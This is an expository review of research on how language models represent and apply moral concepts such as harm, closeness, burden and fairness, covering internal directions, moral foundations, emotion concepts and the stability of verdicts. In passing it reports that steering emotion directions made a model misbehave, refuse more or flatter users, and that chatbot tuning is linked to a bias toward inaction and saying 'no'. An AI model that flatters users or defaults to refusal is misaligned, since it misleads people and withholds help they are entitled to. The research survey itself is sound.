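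The price results need more caution than the grammar results. Cho and colleagues compared the models' estimates with shop prices rather than with people's estimates, so they cannot rule out that people would also value a watch less after reading about a crime. The instructions were also ambiguous. The models had to value the purchasable good in each scenario, but one scenario has a clock on display beside someone selling counterfeit cancer medicine. A model that rated the fake medicine as worthless would seem entangled even if it had only picked the wrong object.

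The distortion was mostly in one direction, from moral value to the other ratings. Every model in the table gave moral ratings that correlated with people's at 0.97 or more, and grammar and price had little effect on them. This is encouraging for moral judgment, but less so for other judgments about a morally loaded case. For example, a model might underrate how tiring a duty is because the person doing it is admirable.

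Cho and colleagues also looked inside the open models, computing the moral direction from 48 sentences about very good deeds and 48 about very bad ones. The direction ordered 464 other scenarios much as people had rated them, but it did not order animals by size or American states by temperature. In many models, sentences that scored high on the moral direction also scored high on the grammar direction, and the correlation reached 0.75 at one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. The price scores were less consistent, rising with moral goodness in early layers and falling with it in middle ones.

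Base versions of three models had the same overlaps, so post-training can't be the only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that a model learns overlapping representations because people use "good" for many things, and that human feedback then adds to the overlap by rewarding all of those things in the same way. Model size did not predict how much a model's representations overlapped.

A correlation between two directions doesn't show that one interferes with the other, so the researchers ran an ablation test, in which they removed the moral direction while the model was rating. To remove it from an activation *x*, they subtract the part that lies along it:

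*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*, where *d* has length 1

Subtracting this part once moves both sentences in the two-number example to (0.8, −0.6), and even the partly aligned grammar direction then gives them equal scores. In the real models, subtracting it once had no reliable effect, so Cho and colleagues subtracted it twice, which reverses the moral score instead of erasing it. In the example, the grammar scores would become −3.4 for the kind sentence and −0.4 for the cruel one, turning a bias in favour of kindness into an equal bias against it.

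Reversing the models' scores on the moral direction improved some of their nonmoral ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and grammar ratings also moved closer to people's. Ratings of animal size did not change. The moral direction therefore affects judgments of grammar and price. Reversal may have worked better than removal because each intervention changed only one layer. Other layers may carry the same moral information, and a reversed score in one layer could offset their contribution. Reversal would be a poor fix in practice, because it also lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68.

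### Moral foundations inside models

Moral goodness is a single scale, but people condemn theft, treason and desecration for apparently different reasons. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped to develop, holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. It also predicts that care and fairness, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities, form another. A rival theory by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray holds that people condemn all such acts because they perceive harm in them. If the text a model learns from reflects this theory, the model might represent every kind of wrong along a single direction for harm.

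Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these moral concerns in seven base models and their tuned versions. They computed a direction for each concern from about 200 short scenarios, using breaches of mere social convention for comparison. They then projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern onto these directions. In all seven base models, posts about a concern tended to score higher on its direction than comparison posts.

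Yu and colleagues overstate their result when they call the directions highly separable. Even at the layers that separated the posts best, in the typical base model a post about authority outscored a comparison post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty about 56% of the time, when chance is 50%. The directions carry information about everyday moral language, but a single post's score does not reliably show what the post is about.

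The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find smaller components of the concerns. In a tuned Llama model, care divided into several features, including one for descriptions of physical suffering and another for emotional distress. This matters for harm because its literal core includes both broken bones and grief, and a model that represents them separately could in principle weigh them separately. In a tuned Qwen model, fairness included a feature for corporate responsibility and business ethics.

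This structure existed before post-training, which made care easier to separate in the smaller Llama model and all five concerns harder to separate in the smallest Qwen model. When Yu and colleagues added a concern's direction to a model's activations, the model endorsed that concern more strongly on a moral questionnaire. Subtracting the direction weakened the endorsement. The change was nearly proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

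Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used a different method on three base models from the OLMo family. For each of six concerns, including liberty, he trained a simple classifier to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences on the same topics, and used the classifier's weights as that concern's direction. The six directions had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. Six directions for non-moral properties such as tense and topic, computed the same way, averaged only 0.013.

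The common part could be moral significance, as the comparison suggests, or just emotional intensity, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson says these can't be distinguished in this experiment. The directions acquired this common part early in training. In the smallest model, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell slowly as the concerns became more distinct.

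The two papers differ more in framing than in data on whether models match the theory. Yu and colleagues stress that the models distinguish the concerns in line with human judgments, and take this as support for the view that morality has several independent parts. Reblitz-Richardson stresses that the directions show no sign of the two groups the theory predicts. But an appendix to Yu and colleagues' paper reports that those groups don't appear in its models either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14.

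Two studies disagree about sanctity. Yu and colleagues found it far from the other concerns in 12 models, including care in most of them. Reblitz-Richardson found that care and sanctity grouped together more often than any other pair, in 10 of the smallest model's 16 layers, and suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable. But the pairing is not very strong. At one of the layers where the directions were stable, care and sanctity had a cosine of 0.23, below the average, while loyalty and authority had the highest, at 0.33. Fairness was also slightly closer to authority than to care at that layer, as in Yu and colleagues' study.

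Neither result is strong evidence against the theory or the models. Six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance even if the predicted grouping had been the best of the ten. Yu and colleagues also point out that the grouping varies across cultures, so a model that doesn't reproduce it may still resemble many people.

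The evidence that models represent morality as several parts is also weaker than it looks. Both studies sorted their examples by moral concern before computing any directions, and sentences about treason and filth use different words, so almost any method would find some difference between them. Reblitz-Richardson also had an algorithm group a model's activations for moral sentences without the labels. The groups barely matched the six concerns, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models can distinguish kinds of wrong, but they don't seem to organise moral sentences mainly by those kinds.

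Reblitz-Richardson also examined dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's agony, which sets care against authority. About 12% of a typical dilemma's direction came from the two concerns in conflict, compared with about 4% from unrelated pairs. He suggests that much of the remainder represents the moral tension itself, but he found that differences in writing style explain part of this remainder, because the dilemmas, unlike the simpler examples, read like stories.

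Neither study tested the bodily metaphors. Yu and colleagues measured fairness using scenarios about cheating and unequal treatment, so their results don't show whether a model connects fairness with balance. Researchers could compute a direction for physical balance from sentences about scales and tightropes, then measure its cosine similarity with the fairness direction. They would need to keep words such as "balanced" out of the fairness examples, or the shared vocabulary alone would make the two directions align.

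### Emotion concepts in place of feelings

People usually learn that cruelty is bad partly through feeling hurt themselves and feeling distress when others are hurt. A text-only model learns about these feelings only from descriptions, but it might still have internal states that serve some of the same functions.

In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), they extracted directions in the model's activations for 171 emotion concepts and found that these varied mainly in valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Psychologists find the same two axes when people rate emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the emotions also formed intuitive families, and that changing the activations along these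 directions could make the model misbehave. Sofroniew and colleagues call the states "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour, and the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

Claude models also train on images, so this study can't show what text alone provides. Other groups have found similar structure in several open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. In one of these studies, steering a model along the valence and arousal axes changed how often it refused requests and how readily it flattered the user.

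*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations* also gives a reason for caution about the resemblance to people. Researchers can recover human ratings of how pleasant words are even from simple word vectors, and pleasantness (valence) is one of the main axes of variation in those vectors, although arousal is not. A model can therefore arrange pleasant and unpleasant words as people do without having anything like a feeling. The arousal axis also seems less robust in language models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) notes that in two open models, the choice of stories used to extract the directions affected arousal's match with human ratings more than valence's.

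Experiments that change the activations are better evidence that a model uses these directions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes pushing a model's activations towards joy or anger as it wrote. Three raters who did not know which text was which agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text broke down into garbled swearing, so the push had changed more than the model's representation of anger.

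The important cases for judgments of harm are those in which nobody mentions a feeling, such as a worker who traps a hand in a machine and finishes the shift. A person who has felt pain may wince on reading this, and the wince helps them see how serious the injury is. If a direction for pain or distress became active in a model reading the same case, and suppressing it made the model rate the injury as less serious, the direction would be helping the model judge seriousness, as the wince helps a person. Fear of being hurt also gives people a stake in the outcome, which the direction would not give the model, but having a stake matters more for motivation than for knowing that the worker was hurt.

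### Does a human-like structure show that a model uses a concept correctly?

A direction that matches human ratings shows only that a model's activations contain the information. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, researchers can find a direction in a model that doesn't use it. The gap between models' ratings and their lists is a mild example, and Qwen2.5 7B is a stronger one. Its price direction ordered a separate set of objects by their real prices with a correlation of 0.77, but when the model had to rate objects in the stories about good and bad deeds, its answers correlated with real prices at only about 0.3. The stories made the task harder, but objects and duties also come up in the middle of stories in real use.

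Amplifying or removing a direction can show that a model uses it, but not that the model applies the concept correctly. When Yu and colleagues added the fairness direction, models endorsed fairness more strongly. This doesn't show that they judged fairness well, since a person can strongly endorse fairness and still be a poor judge of which work rota is fair. Similarly, making a model more concerned about harm may only make it condemn harmless acts.

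A single direction also leaves out most of what people know about a concept. It gives each sentence one score, so it can rank embezzlement as less fair than an honest sale. It can't by itself represent that two people who share a task may each do half, while two witnesses must each tell the whole truth. These inferences depend on how the model combines information about who owes what to whom, so researchers would have to trace that process or test its conclusions.

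A model does not need human-like structure to use a concept correctly. Morality did not affect GPT-5.4 nano's grammar ratings, although separate OpenAI models that turn text into vectors do mix the two. Cho and colleagues suspect that the chat models have the same overlap and correct for it at a later stage, but they could not inspect the models' internals to check. If they are right, the correct answers come from a model whose internal structure differs from people's.

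Studying a model's internal structure is most useful for finding out why it made a mistake. Suppose a model answers that two burglars who have worked together for twenty years are not close friends. It might have learned too little about friendship, or its representation of friendship might be entangled with its moral judgment of burglary. If the answer changes when researchers replace the burglars with bakers, and also when they suppress the moral direction, entanglement is the more likely cause, and more facts about friendship would not help.

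## Do harm and closeness carry over to new cases?

A direction inside a model that orders sentences by harmfulness is weak evidence of how the model will judge a kind of harm absent from its training data. Researchers have to test the model on such cases to find out.

### How to test for it

Researchers can give a model a minimal pair, two cases that differ in one morally important feature, and the verdict should change. They can also reword a case without changing anything that matters morally, and the verdict should stay the same. Neither check is enough alone, because a model that condemned everything would pass every rewording test, and one that answered at random would often pass the minimal-pair test.

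The cases should also be new to the model. Otherwise it could repeat memorised answers, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model psychometrics*. Memorisation is a particular problem in moral psychology, because people have discussed its famous dilemmas online for decades. Researchers can use material written after the model was trained, or alter familiar cases in ways that nobody is likely to have written about.

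Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, altered 30 short scenarios from earlier experiments, sometimes by a single letter. In one original, a man cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and in the altered version he does it to shave him. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

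On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. On the altered ones, the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64, mostly because the models' ratings changed too little. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points between the two versions, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. GPT-4o-mini rated shaving the elder at −3.82, while people rated it at 0.48. Even the ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25.

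All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better. The models might also have treated the stranger versions as misprints, despite instructions that odd wording was not an error.

### How stable are moral verdicts?

Models can also change their verdicts when they shouldn't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used posts from early 2025 to reduce overlap with training data. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault after another model had rewritten the posts in various ways.

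| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the researchers asked again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The order of answering, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions, now in a separate system message | 22.5% |
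| The instructions, now missing altogether | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from a sample of 100 unaltered posts. Trivial details changed no more verdicts than asking again did. The point of view had a much larger effect, but some of that effect may not be error. People who tell their own story may leave out what they did wrong, so a reader has some reason to trust an outsider's account more. Moving the same instructions to a different place gives no reason to change the verdict.

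Without instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice, and they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when given instructions. The 55% figure is rough because another model had to infer a verdict from each piece of advice, and people doing the same task agreed only moderately. Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

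In one post, a man had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three switched to blaming him. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable in the study. The researchers did not measure how often people change their minds under the same edits, and people may waver on such cases too.

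Even small changes in presentation can affect which option a model chooses. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold up. A single answer is therefore weak evidence about a model's concept of harm.

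### Do questionnaires predict advice?

Researchers often measure models' values with questionnaires designed for people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks, for example, whether compassion for those who suffer is the most crucial virtue. They then asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas and compared it with their questionnaire answers, leaving out Centaur because it didn't follow the instructions well enough. If the questionnaire predicts behaviour, models that endorse care more strongly should give more caring advice.

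For all five moral concerns, the correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and their advice was either weakly positive or negative. One of the five was loyalty, which the questionnaire measures partly by asking whether people should be loyal to relatives who have done something wrong. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models answered about as consistently as a comparison group of 144 people, so sensitivity to wording can't be the main reason the scores failed to predict advice. But reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to the moral questions in both orders only 45% of the time.

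The models also gave fairly similar advice, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Their scores for care, based on 37 dilemmas, ranged only from 0.44 to 0.64. Some of the scoring is also debatable. When a beloved dog has bitten a child, the researchers count sparing the dog as advice against care, though many people would see it as care for the dog. Even so, a high score for care on the questionnaire is no reason to expect a model to notice harm when someone asks it for help.

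### Harm without an injury

The most typical harm is bodily, as when one person hits another and the blow causes a painful injury. People also speak of harm when some of these features are missing. The cases in the table are invented.

| Case | Does the wrongdoer touch the victim? | Is there a bodily injury? | Does the victim suffer from it? | Does the victim exist at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
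| A punch breaks a man's jaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false rumour ends a teacher's career | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man's friends betray him and he never finds out | No | No | No | Yes |
| A factory poisons a well, and a child conceived two years later is born with damaged lungs | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that had learned only the bodily prototype of harm would underrate the harm in the lower rows. Schröder and colleagues' scenarios allow a small test of this, because they include a false rumour as well as bodily harm.

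| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lashed his pony with a whip | −1.96 | −3.58 |
| Lashed his pony with a blade of grass | −1.10 | −3.56 |
| Shook a crying baby, causing brain damage | −3.49 | −4.00 |
| Shook a crying baby doll, damaging it | −1.62 | −3.46 |
| Started a false rumour that a colleague used to be a sex worker | −3.14 | −3.85 |
| Started a false rumour that a colleague used to be a teacher | −1.85 | −3.38 |

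GPT-4o-mini, like people, rated the damaging rumour as worse than whipping a pony, so its harsh ratings were not limited to bodily harm. But its ratings hardly changed when the harm was removed. It rated a blade of grass about the same as a whip, and a rumour about teaching almost the same as one about sex work. Its weakness therefore seems general rather than specific to harms without an injury. Three pairs of scenarios and one small model can't support a stronger conclusion.

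Fraud is another harm that doesn't injure the body. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares five models with two groups of people on the case of a physician who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. On a six-point scale, one of the groups rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher for reporting the fraud than for keeping quiet. All five models also rated it higher for reporting, by 0.62 to 2.61 points.

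The models attributed different motives to the physician than people did, though. People rated a physician who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who kept quiet (a change of −0.01), but as more hostile towards colleagues (+0.66). Every model rated the reporting physician as keener to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and its hostility ratings changed less than people's or in the opposite direction. The models correctly treated concealing fraud as wrong, but their ratings did not capture some of people's mixed feelings about those who expose it.

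None of these studies includes a betrayal that nobody discovers or damage to someone not yet born. Philosophers disagree about whether an undiscovered betrayal harms the victim. If harm has to make someone's experience worse, a man whose friends secretly betray him is unharmed, but Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that he still suffers a misfortune. A test would therefore have to check whether a model's answer identifies the point of disagreement. A well poisoned before a child is born is an easier case, because the child is plainly worse off and only the delay is unusual.

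The patients who had hardly felt pain underrated injuries when nobody showed any pain, so another test is whether models need to be told about suffering before they take it into account. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone, with and without vivid details such as terrified screams. The details made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, and raised people's willingness by 10.5 percentage points. Models therefore respond to descriptions of suffering, as people who have felt pain do, but the experiment doesn't measure whether models depend on such descriptions more than people do.

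### Pushing someone and pulling a lever

In the best-known dilemmas about physical contact, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a lever that diverts the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a large person into its path. Most people would pull the lever but would not push the person.

Models often do the same. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* describes a test in early 2025 in which seven models would pull the lever and one declined to choose. Only Gemini would push the person, while six models refused and one again declined to choose. *A moral Turing test* reports a similar effect in two versions of the older GPT-3.5, using personal dilemmas, like the footbridge, and impersonal ones.

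These results don't show that physical contact affects the models' answers. Pushing the person off the bridge also differs from pulling the lever because that person's death is the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the other track is a side effect. The dilemmas are also so famous that a model could have memorized the usual answers without being able to apply them to new cases.

In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues separated these features in experiments with people. In some versions, flipping a switch dropped the person on the bridge through a trapdoor. In another, someone pushed the person with a pole. People objected about as much to the pole as to bare hands, and less to the trapdoor. Their objections depended on the use of muscular force, not on touching the victim or standing nearby.

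The same design would work for testing models in an unfamiliar setting. In an invented example, a heavy barrel is rolling across a ship's deck towards five sleeping sailors, and a sixth sailor's body would stop it. An officer shoves that sailor into its path with bare hands, shoves him with a boathook, or pulls a lever that drops him there through a hatch. The sixth sailor dies as a means of saving the others in every version, so a difference in a model's judgments between the hands and boathook versions would reflect contact, and a difference between the boathook and lever versions would reflect force.

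Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet a dilemma with the options of pushing, switching or doing nothing, along with 11 other scenarios that researchers had earlier given to Iranian participants. Neither model consistently followed rules or consistently saved the most lives. Their answers depended on the scenario, so a single dilemma is a poor guide to how a model weighs physical force.

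### Acts and omissions

A person can also harm someone by doing nothing, as when a nurse withholds a drug. People often judge this less harshly than causing the same harm by acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger omission bias in language models. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

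Part of the problem was a preference for the word "no". A model that answers "no" to both "Should I report my boss?" and "Should I keep quiet about my boss?" has given opposite advice. Cheung and colleagues asked such questions in both forms, including everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

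Wording only partly explains the models' preference for inaction. When asked whether to make a personal sacrifice to help others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but they did so 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before, such as keeping a useful job despite hating it.

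The two biases are unlikely to come from lacking a body, since they differed between models that all lack one. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but Centaur and the version trained only to predict text did not. Cheung and colleagues attribute both biases to the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

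How researchers score refusals can add to the effect. *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning about harm, counts a refusal as choosing the default outcome, because doing nothing also has foreseeable consequences. This makes sense when the model controls the trolley. But a model that is only giving advice leaves the decision to the user when it refuses, so this scoring can make a cautious model look more tolerant of omissions than it is.

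### Where distance misleads

Closeness raises a different problem, because people use one word for being nearby and for being fond of someone. Physical distance is symmetric, which means that the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*. It also satisfies the triangle inequality:

*d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*)

If Nora lives 2 km from Sam, and Sam lives 3 km from Lena, then Nora lives at most 5 km from Lena. Affection doesn't have to work like this. Nora may adore Sam while he hardly thinks about her. Even if Nora and Sam are devoted to each other, and Sam and Lena are too, Nora and Lena may detest each other.

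Obligation can break both rules too. A doctor owes her patient a kind of care that he doesn't owe her. The patient may owe his brother a great deal, but the doctor has no special duty to the brother. A model that took closeness too literally would infer that Nora is Sam's best friend because he is hers, or that the doctor must look after her patient's family. The distances researchers calculate between word vectors are also symmetric, so they can't by themselves represent one-way affection.

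Physical and social distance can also compete. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer imagined passing a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Most people think they ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that they have the same kind of duty to save the life of a stranger on the other side of the world, because distance makes no moral difference in itself. Another philosopher, Frances Kamm, has argued that being near can strengthen a duty to rescue.

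Comparing the pond with a donation to charity is a bad way to test a model's view of distance, because the rescuer at the pond is often the only person who can help and can see the result, while a donor is one of many and has to trust a charity. An invented minimal pair can hold these things constant. You are the only person watching a live video of a child drowning in a pool, and you can drain the pool from your phone for €200. The pool is either ten metres away behind a locked gate or ten thousand kilometres away. In both versions, the child is either your niece or a stranger.

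The model is responding to physical distance if its verdict on the stranger changes with the location, and to kinship if its verdict differs between the niece and the stranger in the same location. Researchers could test nationality the same way by comparing a compatriot who lives abroad with a foreigner who lives next door. None of the studies of partiality described here varied physical distance or compared compatriots with foreigners, so they can't show whether models confuse physical closeness with social closeness.

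### Relatives, friends and strangers

Sauter and Schirmer tested whether the relationship itself changes a model's verdict. They replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, for example by turning a gang's hostages into "your family", and kept the available actions the same. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break a rule to help. Sauter and Schirmer also tested 132 people on 20 of the scenarios.

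For people, the relationship had the largest effect, raising their willingness to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the scenario spelled out the good consequences. Most models responded most to consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, responding more strongly to relationships and emotion. But the effect of a relationship on its answers in each scenario barely correlated with the effect on people's (0.09). For Llama 3.1 70B the correlation was higher, at 0.43, though with only 20 scenarios that difference could easily be due to chance.

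Models that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily agree with them on the effect of relationships. This matters for closeness because a model could match people's judgments about strangers and still give too much or too little weight to the fact that someone is a brother.

Loyalty to someone close can also conflict with the law. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes included fraud, burglary and assaults ranging from a shove in a hallway to a beating that put the victim in hospital. It asked the models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

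All six models were less likely to favour reporting when the culprit was closer, and more likely when the crime was worse. Closeness had the largest effect when they predicted what people would do. When asked what is right, they nearly always favoured reporting, with median rates above 90%, and their own decisions matched these answers more closely than they matched their predictions. For example, o3-mini classed reporting a best friend's burglary as right, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

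The researchers are too harsh in calling the gap an inconsistency that could make models' advice insensitive, since a person can also believe that reporting a brother is right and expect most people to protect him. It is also odd to ask what a model would do when the friend is someone else's and the model has no friends of its own. The models' predictions show they have learned that loyalty grows with closeness, even though they give it less weight in their own verdicts. The study collected answers from only four people, who judged 80 of the cases, so it can't establish how much weight most people would give loyalty.

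Two of Barabadi and colleagues' scenarios are nearly a minimal pair for kinship. In one, a hospital director must decide whether to take a ventilator from a young man to save five patients, and in the other, the patient is the director's son. But the earlier participants rated the options for the young man from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no about the son, so their answers aren't directly comparable.

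### Are human answers the right standard?

All these comparisons judge models against people's answers, but people make mistakes too. In one of Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios, someone helps a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection instead of across it. People rated this +1.76 on average, which is on the ethical side of the scale. Many of them probably misread it as the sentence they expected, the same mistake the study attributes to models.

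Averages can also hide disagreement. People rated a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35 on average, on a scale from −4 to +4, but the standard deviation (how far individual ratings typically are from the average) was 2.93. A model that answered −1.35 would match the average, but perhaps few people hold that view.

People's answers are the right standard for predicting what people will think, even when those answers are biased. When a model gives advice, it matters whether people would stand by an answer once they saw what had produced it. Hardly anyone would defend changing a verdict because the question asked about keeping quiet instead of speaking up, so models should be more consistent than people on such questions. Many parents would defend putting their own child before a stranger's, and advice that ignored this would leave out part of what parents owe their children.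 Physical force and distance are harder cases, because thoughtful people who know that these factors affect judgments still disagree about whether they should. It may be defensible to treat pushing the sailor and pulling the lever as equally acceptable, but a model that does so should still predict that most of the crew would see a difference.

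## Do burden and fairness as balance carry over to new cases?

When people speak of sharing a burden or balancing competing claims, they treat duties and claims as amounts to divide or compare. This often works, as when two neighbours split the job of clearing snow or two colleagues split a bonus. But two witnesses can't split the duty to tell the truth, guilt may not divide, and several ways of splitting a bonus can all seem balanced. A model that relies too heavily on either metaphor will probably make mistakes in cases like these.

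### Where duties stop behaving like loads

Each property of a load in the table holds for some duties and fails for others. The cases are invented.

| Property of a load | A duty that has it | A duty that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weigh more than one | Tom promises his mother to paint her fence and his sister to paint hers | Tom promises both his mother and his sister that he will paint his mother's fence |
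| It tires the bearer | A volunteer has promised to work a weekly shift that she dreads | A volunteer has promised to work a weekly shift that she loves |
| Someone else can take it over | Tom pays a courier to return a drill he borrowed | Tom pays a courier to apologise for breaking the drill |
| Two bearers each carry less | Two neighbours agree to clear a path of snow | Two neighbours agree to keep a secret |

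In the second fence case, painting one fence keeps both promises. The volunteer who loves her shift is just as obliged to turn up as the one who dreads hers. A courier can't make Tom's apology for him, and neither neighbour may tell half the secret. People presumably reach these judgments by thinking about promises rather than by feeling a weight, since holding a heavy clipboard doesn't seem to affect their moral judgments. A model's lack of a body should therefore matter little here.

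There seems to be no published test of models on cases like these, or on how demanding a duty can become before it stops binding. The closest are the dilemmas about personal sacrifice that Cheung and colleagues gave to models, but these varied whether helping meant acting or carrying on as before, not how large the sacrifice was. Researchers could test this by increasing the sacrifice needed to keep one promise. People would disagree about exactly when Tom may leave the fence unpainted, but a model would be plainly wrong to say he must paint it on the day of his heart surgery.

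### Does guilt divide?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are responsible too. He rejected the idea that guilt is a fixed amount, divided like a pie into smaller slices as more people arrive. If it were, a man who planned to poison a rival could halve his guilt by recruiting an accomplice.

Suppose two people each put a lethal dose in the same rival's glass. Each has done everything a lone poisoner would have done, so it is hard to see why either should be only half as guilty. Now suppose each puts in half a lethal dose. Some philosophers think each is less responsible for the death in this case, because each only contributed to it, while on Zimmerman's view each is as responsible as before. A model that answers "half each" in both cases is probably treating guilt as a load that the two people divide between them.

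Some formal theories do divide blame in this way. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) divides a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount they add when members join the group one at a time, across every possible order. In a simplified version of the poisoning, a certain death counts as 1 and no death as 0.

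| | First to join adds | Second to join adds | Each poisoner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives a lethal dose | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Each gives half a lethal dose | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The answer is the same in both versions because Shapley values always add up to the group's total, as the parts of a load do. The paper also mentions a 1968 argument by Cooper that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members.

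Ordinary people's judgments fall somewhere between these views. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* found that people assigned less punishment to each person who took part in a killing than to someone who killed alone. This held for intentional and accidental deaths but not for failed attempts, and the reduction was much smaller for acts with no victim, such as eating a dead person's flesh as a group. The researchers think people see each member of a group as having caused less of the harm. This explains the results better than the idea that people simply divide guilt by the number of offenders, because they would then have done so in all these cases.

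The reduction may also depend on whether people see a group as one unit. *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* reports no difference in punishment between an individual and a group of three who always appeared together. But in the paper's reanalysis of another game, punishment fell as more players broke the norm.

Compensation has a fixed total even if guilt doesn't, because a victim should recover what they lost and no more. But wrongdoers don't always split that total equally. In an example from *Responsibility and blame*, Ned is owed $100 for damage that Suzy and Billy caused. Under joint and several liability, a standard doctrine in American tort law, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy is broke. A model asked "Who is to blame, and who should pay?" therefore needs to treat the two questions differently.

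### How models assign blame and compensation

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on cases in which several people contributed to the same harm. In one, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses the building they are in, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. Models rated each person's responsibility and blame separately as none, low, medium or high. This format suits the question of whether guilt is divided among the people involved, because a model can give all of them the highest rating.

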